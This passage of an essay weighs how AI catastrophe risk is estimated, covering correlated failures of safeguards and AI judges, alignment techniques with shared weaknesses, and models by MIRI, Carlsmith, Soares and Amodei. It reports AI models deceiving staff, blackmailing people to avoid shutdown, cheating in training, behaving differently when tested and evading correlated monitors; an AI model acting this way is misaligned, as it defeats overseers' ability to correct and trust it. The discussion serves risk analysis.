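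About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact mathematics, but a computer's limited precision makes it fail in borderline cases. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Copying between classmates is an unlikely explanation, since all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared at both universities. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same error. When they asked the students which parts were most difficult, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

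Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Their experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misdescribing their work.

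Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Each of 23 models, run across five agent systems, wrote the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

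Variety in companies and languages gave little protection. Ron and colleagues looked at pairs of programs that came from different agent systems and had each failed at least once. In 87 of the 158 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. When asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

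Redundancy still helped. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million, and groups of three that voted failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group of three would have failed about 0.3 times in a million. Anyone who multiplied the separate rates would therefore have underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of about 400.

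These experiments were possible because the programs were easy to test a million times. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. The problem is at least as bad for protections against an AI catastrophe. Nobody could run enough trials to confirm a joint failure rate of one in ten billion, so anyone claiming a rate that low has to argue why the layers would fail for different reasons.

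### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai try to work out which alignment techniques would fail for the same reasons. They consider seven:

- *Human feedback* trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- *AI feedback* uses ratings from another model that follows written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* has a less capable supervisor train a more capable model.
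- *Debate* sets two AIs against each other in front of a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person divide hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains those AIs on the results.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

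They then ask which of these would probably fail under each of seven conditions. They call the conditions "failure modes", though each one only defeats a safeguard.

| Condition | Techniques likely to fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot or will not bear the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
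| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
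| Lessons from alignment training carry over dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheapest to use with today's models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. A company that used all three would have much less protection than three independent safeguards would give. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share fewer weaknesses with these three but cost much more, so competing companies have a reason to avoid them. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, though nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. Debate might expose a deceptive model, and representation engineering might cover most of debate's weak points.

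Dung and Mai reached their verdicts by reasoning about each technique, without an experiment, and call the analysis exploratory. Some of the verdicts are inconsistent. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as having no problem with deception or collusion, but they write elsewhere that it may be prone to both. The table also doesn't show how often the conditions that expose a shared weakness will arise, so it can't be used to estimate a correlation. They do cite one experimental result consistent with their analysis. Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that three standard methods, including human feedback and training against deliberately difficult inputs, together failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

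Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety testing and government controls. These may fail for quite different reasons from training methods, so a company's full set of defences may be more varied than the table suggests.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models to check the work of other AI models. This adds a separate layer of protection only if the checker can spot the first model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

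Some agreement is natural, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with another measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. So as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model becomes less likely to catch those that remain.

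*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the closest match to the three-layer example. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each model was wrong on about a third of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on the same 51. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

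Kohli converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges would never be worth more than 1 ÷ φ, or about 2.6. In the three-layer example the correlation between any two layers is 0.47, so the example is somewhat more pessimistic than Kohli's average but well within the range of 0.16 to 0.60 that Kohli found between pairs of models.

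Ambiguous items seem to explain little of the panel's shortfall compared with independent voting. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, and on some items those people disagreed a lot. But even on items where at least 80 percent of them agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 votes. Differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, accounted for just 7 percent of the shortfall. By a rougher estimate, panels of people were worth four to six votes on the same kinds of task, so human reviewers may add more independence than another model would.

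AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

An obvious remedy is to choose a checker from a different company or model family, but this helps less than one might hope. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of 15 models on estimation questions, models from the same family had errors no more closely correlated, as far as the data could show, than models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues explain why even a real drop in correlation may achieve little. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they accept the same false claim at a rate of

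p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 10 percent of false claims, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises the share that both miss from 1 percent to 3.7 percent. Lowering the correlation or the individual error rates would help, but a checker that differs more from the other may also be less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading each model's judgements from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, the rate of shared mistakes rose slightly.

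Measuring how models produce their answers may be a better way to choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their written answers together. The more two models' answers have in common, the smaller the combined file. Models that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Choosing models this way can therefore reduce the dependence between them, though so far only modestly.

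Wrong answers to test questions are very different from a catastrophe, and none of these studies measured how often a complete set of real safeguards fails. Their results may also understate how often checks on a hostile AI would fail together. The test questions were not designed to fool every model at once, whereas an AI trying to get past its overseers would look for the cases that they all miss.

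### One flaw or thirty

One calculation can combine both kinds of dependence. Suppose 30 dangers each arise once and meet three layers of protection, and each layer fails 10 percent of the time. A danger that gets through all three becomes a catastrophe.

| How the safeguards fail | Chance of each catastrophe | Chance of surviving all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| All layers fail independently | 0.1% | 97% |
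| Each danger has its own shared flaw, present 5 percent of the time | 5% | 21% |
| A single flaw, present 5 percent of the time, defeats the safeguards against every danger | 5% | 95% |

In the second row, shared flaws reduce the chance of survival from 97 percent to 21 percent, the same as in the running example. Someone who had tested every layer separately and multiplied the results would still expect 97 percent.

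In the third row, each catastrophe still has a 5 percent chance, but they all happen in the same worlds. Survival is almost as likely as with independent layers. If researchers found and fixed the shared flaw, the chance of survival would rise to 99.6 percent, whereas fixing one of the thirty flaws in the second row would raise it only from 21 to about 22 percent.

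## How the argument compares with single-cause models of AI catastrophe

If one flaw can defeat the safeguards against every danger, one mechanism might also produce nearly all of the danger, as *single-cause models* assume. That mechanism is usually a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses people in every field) whose goals conflict with human survival. Someone who accepts such a model can reach the minefield argument's 79 percent risk without combining many small risks.

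### One lethal mechanism

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, has long defended a single-cause model. The argument of MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) has four steps:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

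Much of the evidence for the first step comes from tasks that computers have already taken over. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professional Go players to never losing one against the strongest. Computers also have more room to improve than brains do. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

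MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", but it thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this.

The conclusion depends on all four steps being true. If each step had a 94 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, there would be a 78 percent chance that all four were true, about the same as the total risk in the running example. Critics therefore need to find only one weak step. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for gaps in a similar series of steps, starting with the claim that any superhuman AI is likely to be goal-directed.

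### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith also studied AI systems with the wrong goals, but was much less sure of each step in the argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) considers systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, research or persuasion. In the paper's argument, a catastrophe by 2070 requires six premises to hold.

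| Premise | Chance, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
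| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to over 10 percent. He had always asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. Low and high guesses for the premises gave overall estimates from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. Anyone who now considers the first two premises settled would get about 10 percent by multiplying the other four.

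Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI models. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was "substantially more worried" about misalignment than he thought people at Anthropic typically were.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares thought that even 5 percent was far too low. He worked mainly from a shorter, three-premise version of the argument.

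| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| The systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times as high as Carlsmith's. The third premise accounts for a factor of nearly five, and the first for a factor of 1.3. So Soares and Carlsmith disagree more about whether humanity could stop powerful AI from taking over than about when it will arrive.

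Soares also objected to the method of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. He argued that people who want to seem reasonable tend to give each uncertain step roughly even odds, so six steps give a total of about 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. He called this the multi-stage fallacy. In his view, people also underestimate how much the truth of the early steps should raise their confidence in the later ones. When Soares put his own quick numbers on the six-step version, he got 69 percent instead of 77, and he suspected that he had made the same mistake.

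Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to be true. If someone predicts that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should multiply several small probabilities. The skill is in splitting an argument at its natural divisions. If one factor, such as general incompetence, drives several premises, it should become a premise itself.

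### Lists of what survival requires

Soares suggested that anyone who breaks catastrophe into steps should also break survival into steps. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and competent researchers who take the problem seriously. If the chances of these are 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of getting all three is 22.5 percent. Soares chose these numbers as an illustration, and his own view was bleaker.

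This is a small version of the many-routes model, in which failing any one requirement is enough for catastrophe. Soares's longer list has the same form. It requires, for instance, that at least one leading organisation know of a way to protect the world with AI and have time to carry it out, and that its staff not leak the technology or split into rival groups.

The multi-stage fallacy can make this kind of list too pessimistic. Someone who is reluctant to go above 95 percent for anything uncertain will get a 21 percent chance of survival from any list of thirty requirements.

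The requirements may also not be strictly necessary. Carlsmith pointed out that humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with less competent researchers if the problem turned out to be easy. If humanity had a 20 percent chance of surviving without meeting all three requirements, its overall chance would be 38 percent instead of 22.5 percent.

Carlsmith's own model has the opposite gap, because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. His total is therefore a minimum for the risk of catastrophe, while the total from a list of survival requirements is a minimum for the chance of survival. A 5 percent minimum risk of catastrophe is compatible with a 22.5 percent minimum chance of survival, and together they allow a risk anywhere from 5 to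 77.5 percent.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity could survive. They describe four:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
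- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true, so it is destroyed only if all four fail. The risk of destruction is the chance that the first story fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each story has a 50 percent chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6 percent. A pessimist who gives each story a 10 percent chance gets a risk of 66 percent, and an optimist who gives each a 90 percent chance gets 0.01 percent. Their ninefold difference about each story produces a 6,561-fold difference in the risk.

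Cappelen and colleagues see a serious obstacle to each story. AI keeps attracting money and talent, and no single country or company can stop the race. Competition for resources and our efforts to control AI could bring its goals into conflict with ours. Overseeing increasingly powerful systems would require increasingly reliable methods.

They conclude that the risk is at least 5 percent. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance. To estimate the risk at below 5 percent, that person must be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would work if AI became extremely powerful anyway.

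It is hard to estimate how likely each story is to fail once the earlier ones have failed. If countries have failed to agree on a ban, developers may also be racing too fast to align their systems, so estimates that treat the stories as independent will be too optimistic. The overall probabilities of catastrophe also can't be compared directly with those from the other models. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and count a drastic loss of population or of human autonomy as destruction, while Carlsmith stops at 2070.

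The four models have these logical forms:

| Model | Catastrophe happens if | Humanity survives if |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's single cause | Someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Nobody does |
| Carlsmith's premises | All six hold | Any one fails |
| Soares's requirements | Any one goes unmet | All are met |
| Survival stories | All four fail | Any one comes true |

Carlsmith's model has the same form as the survival stories, and some of his premises correspond to particular stories. His first premise fails if there is a technical plateau, and his third fails if alignment is easy enough. The table's first row simplifies MIRI's view, which allows a small chance of getting lucky.

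### Amodei's many traps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position close to the minefield argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He rejects the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. He calls it a vague argument about incentives that its supporters mistake for proof, and says that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often such tidy arguments turn out wrong. In his experience, models acquire a range of humanlike personalities from their training text and do not focus solely on one goal.

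But Amodei thinks many stranger things could go wrong. An AI might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel. It might decide that humans deserve extinction because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat all other players. Only some odd behaviours will persist, and only some of those will be destructive, but he says "we don't need a specific narrow story" to see the danger. Developers can deal with any one of these "traps" once they know about it. However, there are probably a vast number, and some may become evident only when it is too late.

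This resembles the first and third premises of the minefield argument, yet Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully. The two views are consistent because a vast number of traps can still add up to a small total risk. A trap is also only the start of a failure, since an AI with a dangerous personality still has to escape detection and overcome resistance.

Amodei's critics said that he had misdescribed the view he rejects. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replied that the pessimists' case does not require an AI with one narrow goal. He quoted MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples would act just like one that wants only paperclips. Power is useful in either case. Mowshowitz also expects AI systems to lose their psychological quirks as they become more capable.

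If he is right, today's varied failures will merge into one as AI improves, and a single-cause model will describe the most dangerous part of the transition. Amodei expects the variety to last. Experiments on current AI systems can't settle the dispute, because it is about more capable systems.

### Harms that add up

In both Amodei's account and MIRI's, a single AI that goes wrong could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of danger "decisive" and describes another, "accumulative" kind. Misinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, job losses and other harms might gradually weaken institutions and public trust. None of these harms would be fatal alone, but they would make each other worse until a modest shock caused a collapse from which civilisation could not recover.

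This model drops the minefield argument's second premise, because no single harm is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that there are 30 independent harms, that each has an even chance of happening, and that society collapses if 13 or more of them do. The chance of collapse is 82 percent, close to the risk in the running example. But preventing three of the harms lowers it to 65 percent, whereas removing three of the thirty mines lowers the risk only from 79 to 75 percent. Preventing some of the harms therefore helps more when catastrophe depends on a threshold. If the harms also make one another more likely, preventing a few would help even more.

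Society could also repair some of the damage before the total reached the threshold, whereas stepping on a mine cannot be undone. Kasirzadeh does not specify where the threshold lies, so we cannot use the model to tell how close society is to collapse.

### The same risk from one cause or from thirty

Suppose two people both put the risk of catastrophe at 79 percent. One attributes it to a single mechanism, and the other to thirty independent mines, each with a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe. They should plan differently even though they should be equally worried.

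Completely fixing the single cause would guarantee survival, while removing one mine would add only about a percentage point. Halving the chance of the single catastrophe would raise the chance of survival to 61 percent, and it would take the removal of about twenty mines to match that. Someone who expects a single cause should therefore put most resources into that problem, even if success is unlikely, while someone who expects a minefield should look for measures that reduce many dangers at once. Halving the risk from every mine would raise the chance of survival to 47 percent.

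Real fixes can also have side effects. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Similarly, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen? (2026)* points out that restricting access to powerful AI may reduce some risks but make it easier for a few people to concentrate power.

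Early failures should also look different under the two models. If there are thirty separate risks, near misses should have little in common, and fixing the cause of one should do little to prevent the next. If there is a single cause, the same problem should keep returning in new forms, or there may be hardly any warning, because an AI with the wrong goals has reason to behave well until people can no longer stop it.

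Carlsmith expected warnings. He thought it plausible that AI systems would steal money or seize infrastructure, and that people would contain them and respond with recalls, laws and treaties. Soares expected few warnings, because he thought hardly any systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this view and was considering a higher probability for his fifth premise.

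The two people would therefore draw different conclusions from a quiet period. If humanity has safely passed 15 of the 30 mines, its chance of surviving the rest is 46 percent. If the whole risk comes from a superintelligence that nobody has built yet, the chance is still 21 percent.

The failures Amodei reports from Anthropic's experiments fit either view. One model deceived Anthropic's employees after receiving training data that portrayed the company as evil. In another experiment, a model that expected to be shut down sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible for the shutdown. A third cheated in training despite instructions not to, then became destructive in other ways. Anthropic solved that last problem by telling the model that cheating was welcome.

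The cases had different triggers, and one had a cure specific to it, which suggests that they are separate risks. But someone who favours a single cause can point out that in each case training produced something the developers did not intend.

People who hold these models should also be reassured by different evidence. If researchers could read an AI's goals from its internal workings and show that they stayed the same as it became more capable, someone who believes in a single cause should become much more optimistic, but someone who believes in thirty mines might rule out only a few of them. Soares would be reassured by a rapid rise in human competence about AGI. In the other two models, one favourable discovery could be enough, because a single false premise or successful survival story prevents the catastrophe.

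On any of these views, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it seems. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety evaluations as tests, and that another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it wasn't being tested.

### Is there safe ground between the mines?

Some pessimists think the minefield image is too comforting, because most of the ground in a minefield is safe and a person who takes one careless step will probably live. Soares thinks that most possible futures end in ruin and that survival means keeping to "a treacherous and narrow course", which he compares to walking a tightrope. If he is right, identifying dangers one by one would achieve little, because nearly every course would be dangerous. People would need to identify the few safe ones instead.

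The product rule still applies to this view, although the individual dangers are no longer small. If survival depended on meeting five independent requirements, each with a 50 percent chance of being met, the chance of survival would be about 3 percent.

The risk also depends on how developers choose among possible AI systems. Even if most of those systems would be lethal, developers can still arrive at a safe one because they don't choose at random. They test their systems and retrain the ones that misbehave.

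In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that developers can't control an AI's goals well enough, because they can train it safely only while it is too weak to kill them. They must then hope that its good behaviour carries over to much higher levels of ability. Some problems may first appear at those levels, or return after an early fix seemed to work. So whether there is a safe way through the transition depends largely on the third step of MIRI's argument, that a superintelligence is very likely to have the wrong goals.

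### Failures that would not kill everyone

Other critics think most of the supposed mines are not lethal. titotal, who also doubts that an early rogue AI would win, objected that Soares's post treats the alignment problem and existential risk as the same thing. An AI could do many things its developers don't want without causing human extinction. If only one in ten of the thirty failures were lethal, each 5 percent chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.5 percent, and the chance of survival would rise from 21 to 86 percent.

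A takeover may be hard. New weapons usually require physical experiments, which take time and could expose the plan. An AI that rebelled too early would also alert people to the danger, and they could then make the next attempt harder.

Bensinger supported his claim that human intelligence is easy to surpass by adding, under Soares's post, that scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution. Most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. These are good reasons to expect AI to become far more intelligent than people, but weaker reasons to expect it to win, since winning may also take resources, experiments and luck.

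The objection also applies to single-cause models. If a rogue superintelligence would probably lose, the fourth step of MIRI's argument fails, which removes nearly all of the estimated risk.

### Many symptoms of one cause

A long list of dangers doesn't always describe a minefield of separate risks. Many of the numbered "lethalities" in *AGI Ruin* are reasons why it is hard to align a dangerous AI correctly on the first critical try, and Yudkowsky says that practically all of the lethality comes from having to do so. He argues, for instance, that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere, that an AI may hide its goals, and that nobody can tell researchers which problems are the important ones. Giving each item its own 5 percent chance of catastrophe would therefore count the same risk many times.

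One can test whether the dangers on a list share a suspected cause by imagining that cause fixed and seeing which dangers remain. Yudkowsky thinks that if researchers could build a powerful AI that was not almost certain to kill everyone, they could probably get the risk below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. That would be true if the risk came from one big problem rather than thirty separate ones.

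Amodei's traps may also have a single source, because they all come from a training process too complicated for anyone to predict. Anthropic's approach partly reflects this. It looks for individual traps, but it also trains its models on a document of values and principles, which it calls a constitution, in the hope that good character will carry over to situations nobody foresaw. If this works, it will remove many traps at once, but a failure could be just as widespread. Amodei also warns that AI companies share training techniques that may fail together.

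But solving alignment would not remove every danger. Amodei lists five kinds of risk, and the AI's own goals are only the first. An AI that faithfully followed instructions could still help a terrorist kill millions or a dictator seize power. It could also cause mass unemployment, or change the world too quickly in ways nobody can foresee. Soares considers misuse a much more moderate and tractable problem than misalignment, so in his view most of the total risk would still come from one cause.

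The number of independent dangers may therefore be closer to Amodei's five than to thirty. Five could still produce a 79 percent risk, but only if each had a 26 percent chance of causing catastrophe. That is too high to fit the minefield argument's premise that each danger is improbable.

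## How well anyone can count the failure modes

Amodei lists five kinds of risk from AI. The March 2026 version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has 1,725 entries. Survival depends on the total danger, but most people who try to estimate it start from a list. They may overestimate the total by exaggerating the dangers on the list, and a longer list gives them more chances to do so. They may also underestimate it by forgetting that the list leaves some dangers out.

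### Small exaggerations on a long list

People may slightly overestimate each danger, because a few percent feels like a natural estimate for anything possible but unlikely. This hardly matters for a single danger, but the errors accumulate over a long list. Suppose 30 independent failure modes each have a true chance of 1 percent, and someone estimates each at 3 percent. The real chance of survival is 74 percent, but the estimated chance is 40 percent. With a hundred failure modes, the real chance is 37 percent and the estimated chance is 5 percent.

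An airliner can crash in hundreds of ways. If each had a 3 percent chance of happening per flight, almost every flight would crash. Millions of safe landings show that 3 percent is far too high, but we have no such record for the transition to advanced AI that we could use to check whether a list of risks is inflated.

### Multiplying an event away

The multi-stage fallacy, Soares's objection to Carlsmith's six premises, comes from the same habit, though in Carlsmith's case it made catastrophe look too unlikely. Yudkowsky, who calls it the *multiple-stage fallacy*, illustrated it with a forecast by statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him at best a 50 percent chance of passing each one, which made his chance of winning the nomination at most 2 percent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed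 four. Silver's figures for the last two would have given him a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent, and he won the nomination.

Like Soares, Yudkowsky said that people choose middling probabilities and don't adjust the later ones enough for the success of the earlier stages. He added that other routes to the outcome may skip some of the stages, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a blog post, quotes his explanation and responds to it.

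Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger's own estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Yudkowsky had called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". The blogger replied that the probability for each stage already took the earlier stages into account. The chance that the cryonics company would go out of business, for instance, assumed that society hadn't collapsed. The blogger also saw only one serious route to revival, and had wanted the answer to be favourable. But the blogger agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

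The blogger still thought the method was good, because it makes large, uncertain questions easier to work on and helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do. Businesses often use it to predict how many potential customers will get through every step of a sale, and the blogger said this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. Two bad examples don't show that the method usually fails. But a business can check its estimates against thousands of customers, and nobody can do that for cryonics or AI.

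Like the minefield argument, the cryonics estimate lists things that could go wrong, any one of which would be fatal. Its first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75 percent chance of failure. The blogger later fixed this.

When any one failure is enough to cause catastrophe, giving each a middling probability makes catastrophe look too likely. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. It is harder to notice than the usual version because people who argue this way rarely write down the numbers. They say there are many routes to disaster and leave the reader to imagine the total. This form of argument exaggerates the risk only if it sets the individual chances too high or ignores a cause that the failures share.

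One safeguard is to estimate the total risk directly and compare it with the total implied by the individual estimates. The blogger's example is someone who puts the chance of a war at 50 percent, and the chances of war with Russia and war with China at 50 percent each. These figures are consistent only if the country would fight both or neither. Similarly, a person who thinks the overall risk from AI is 20 percent cannot also believe in 30 independent failure modes at 5 percent each. The comparison doesn't show which figure to change.

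### Naming a danger makes it seem more likely

*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, which would explain some of these inconsistencies. "Death from heart disease, lung cancer or some other natural cause" describes the same event as "death from a natural cause", but people usually judge it to be more likely. Psychologists call this kind of detailed description *unpacking*.

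The theory says that when people compare a possibility A with an alternative B, they judge the probability of A to be

s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the "support" for each description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. Unpacking A can increase its support, either because it reminds people of cases they had forgotten or because it draws attention to cases they already had in mind. Unpacking B lowers the judged probability of A. If people judge each part of A separately, the total support can be greater still.

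*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read a description of a young woman with pain in her lower abdomen. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. In the second group, the estimates for the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities, came to 69 percent. The second group's estimate for gastroenteritis was 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group.

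In a second experiment, 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor judged the chance of only one outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so the total should be 100 percent. The exaggeration appeared only when a question left several alternatives unmentioned. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked one group of medical students for the chance that the same patient would survive his stay in hospital, and another group for the chance that he would die. The averages were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99, so the students were not simply exaggerating the chance of whatever they were asked about.

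Unpacking can also change decisions. In another case, 32 percent of medical students recommended a brain scan after reading a list of five possible diagnoses, but only 20 percent did when the text named just sinusitis. The effect also appears outside medicine. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, experienced auditors from large accounting firms judged a hypothesis more than twice as likely when it was unpacked into four.

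These results suggest that asking about AI dangers one at a time may inflate the estimates. If the 5 percent estimates in the running example were as inflated as the Tel Aviv doctors' answers, the true figures would be about 3 percent, and the chance of surviving all 30 failure modes would be about 40 percent instead of 21.

Support theory predicts that the two ways of asking will give different answers, but not which will be closer to the truth. The Tel Aviv estimates were too high compared with published medical records, while the Stanford doctors may have done better with the longer list because it reminded them of illnesses they had overlooked.

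Naming examples can also make a category seem less likely. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked students questions such as how likely it was that a cheerful eight-year-old girl hated some types of pets. The average answer to such questions was 56 percent, and 57 percent when the question named a typical example, such as tarantulas. It fell to 45 percent when the question named an atypical example, such as horses, even though the question still covered every other type of pet. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people normally judge a category by its typical members, and that naming an atypical one lowers their estimate. If so, a list of AI dangers that includes Amodei's video-game scenario might make the whole category seem less likely.

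*Generating Support* (Eva and Brooks, 1999) suggests that a longer list gives people the impression that the whole category is larger, even if they don't think of any further examples. It is rational to give a larger category a higher probability, but how well a list supports that impression depends on how thoroughly people searched. Thirty dangers listed in an afternoon suggest that there are many more to find, whereas thirty found after years of searching suggest that the list is nearly complete.

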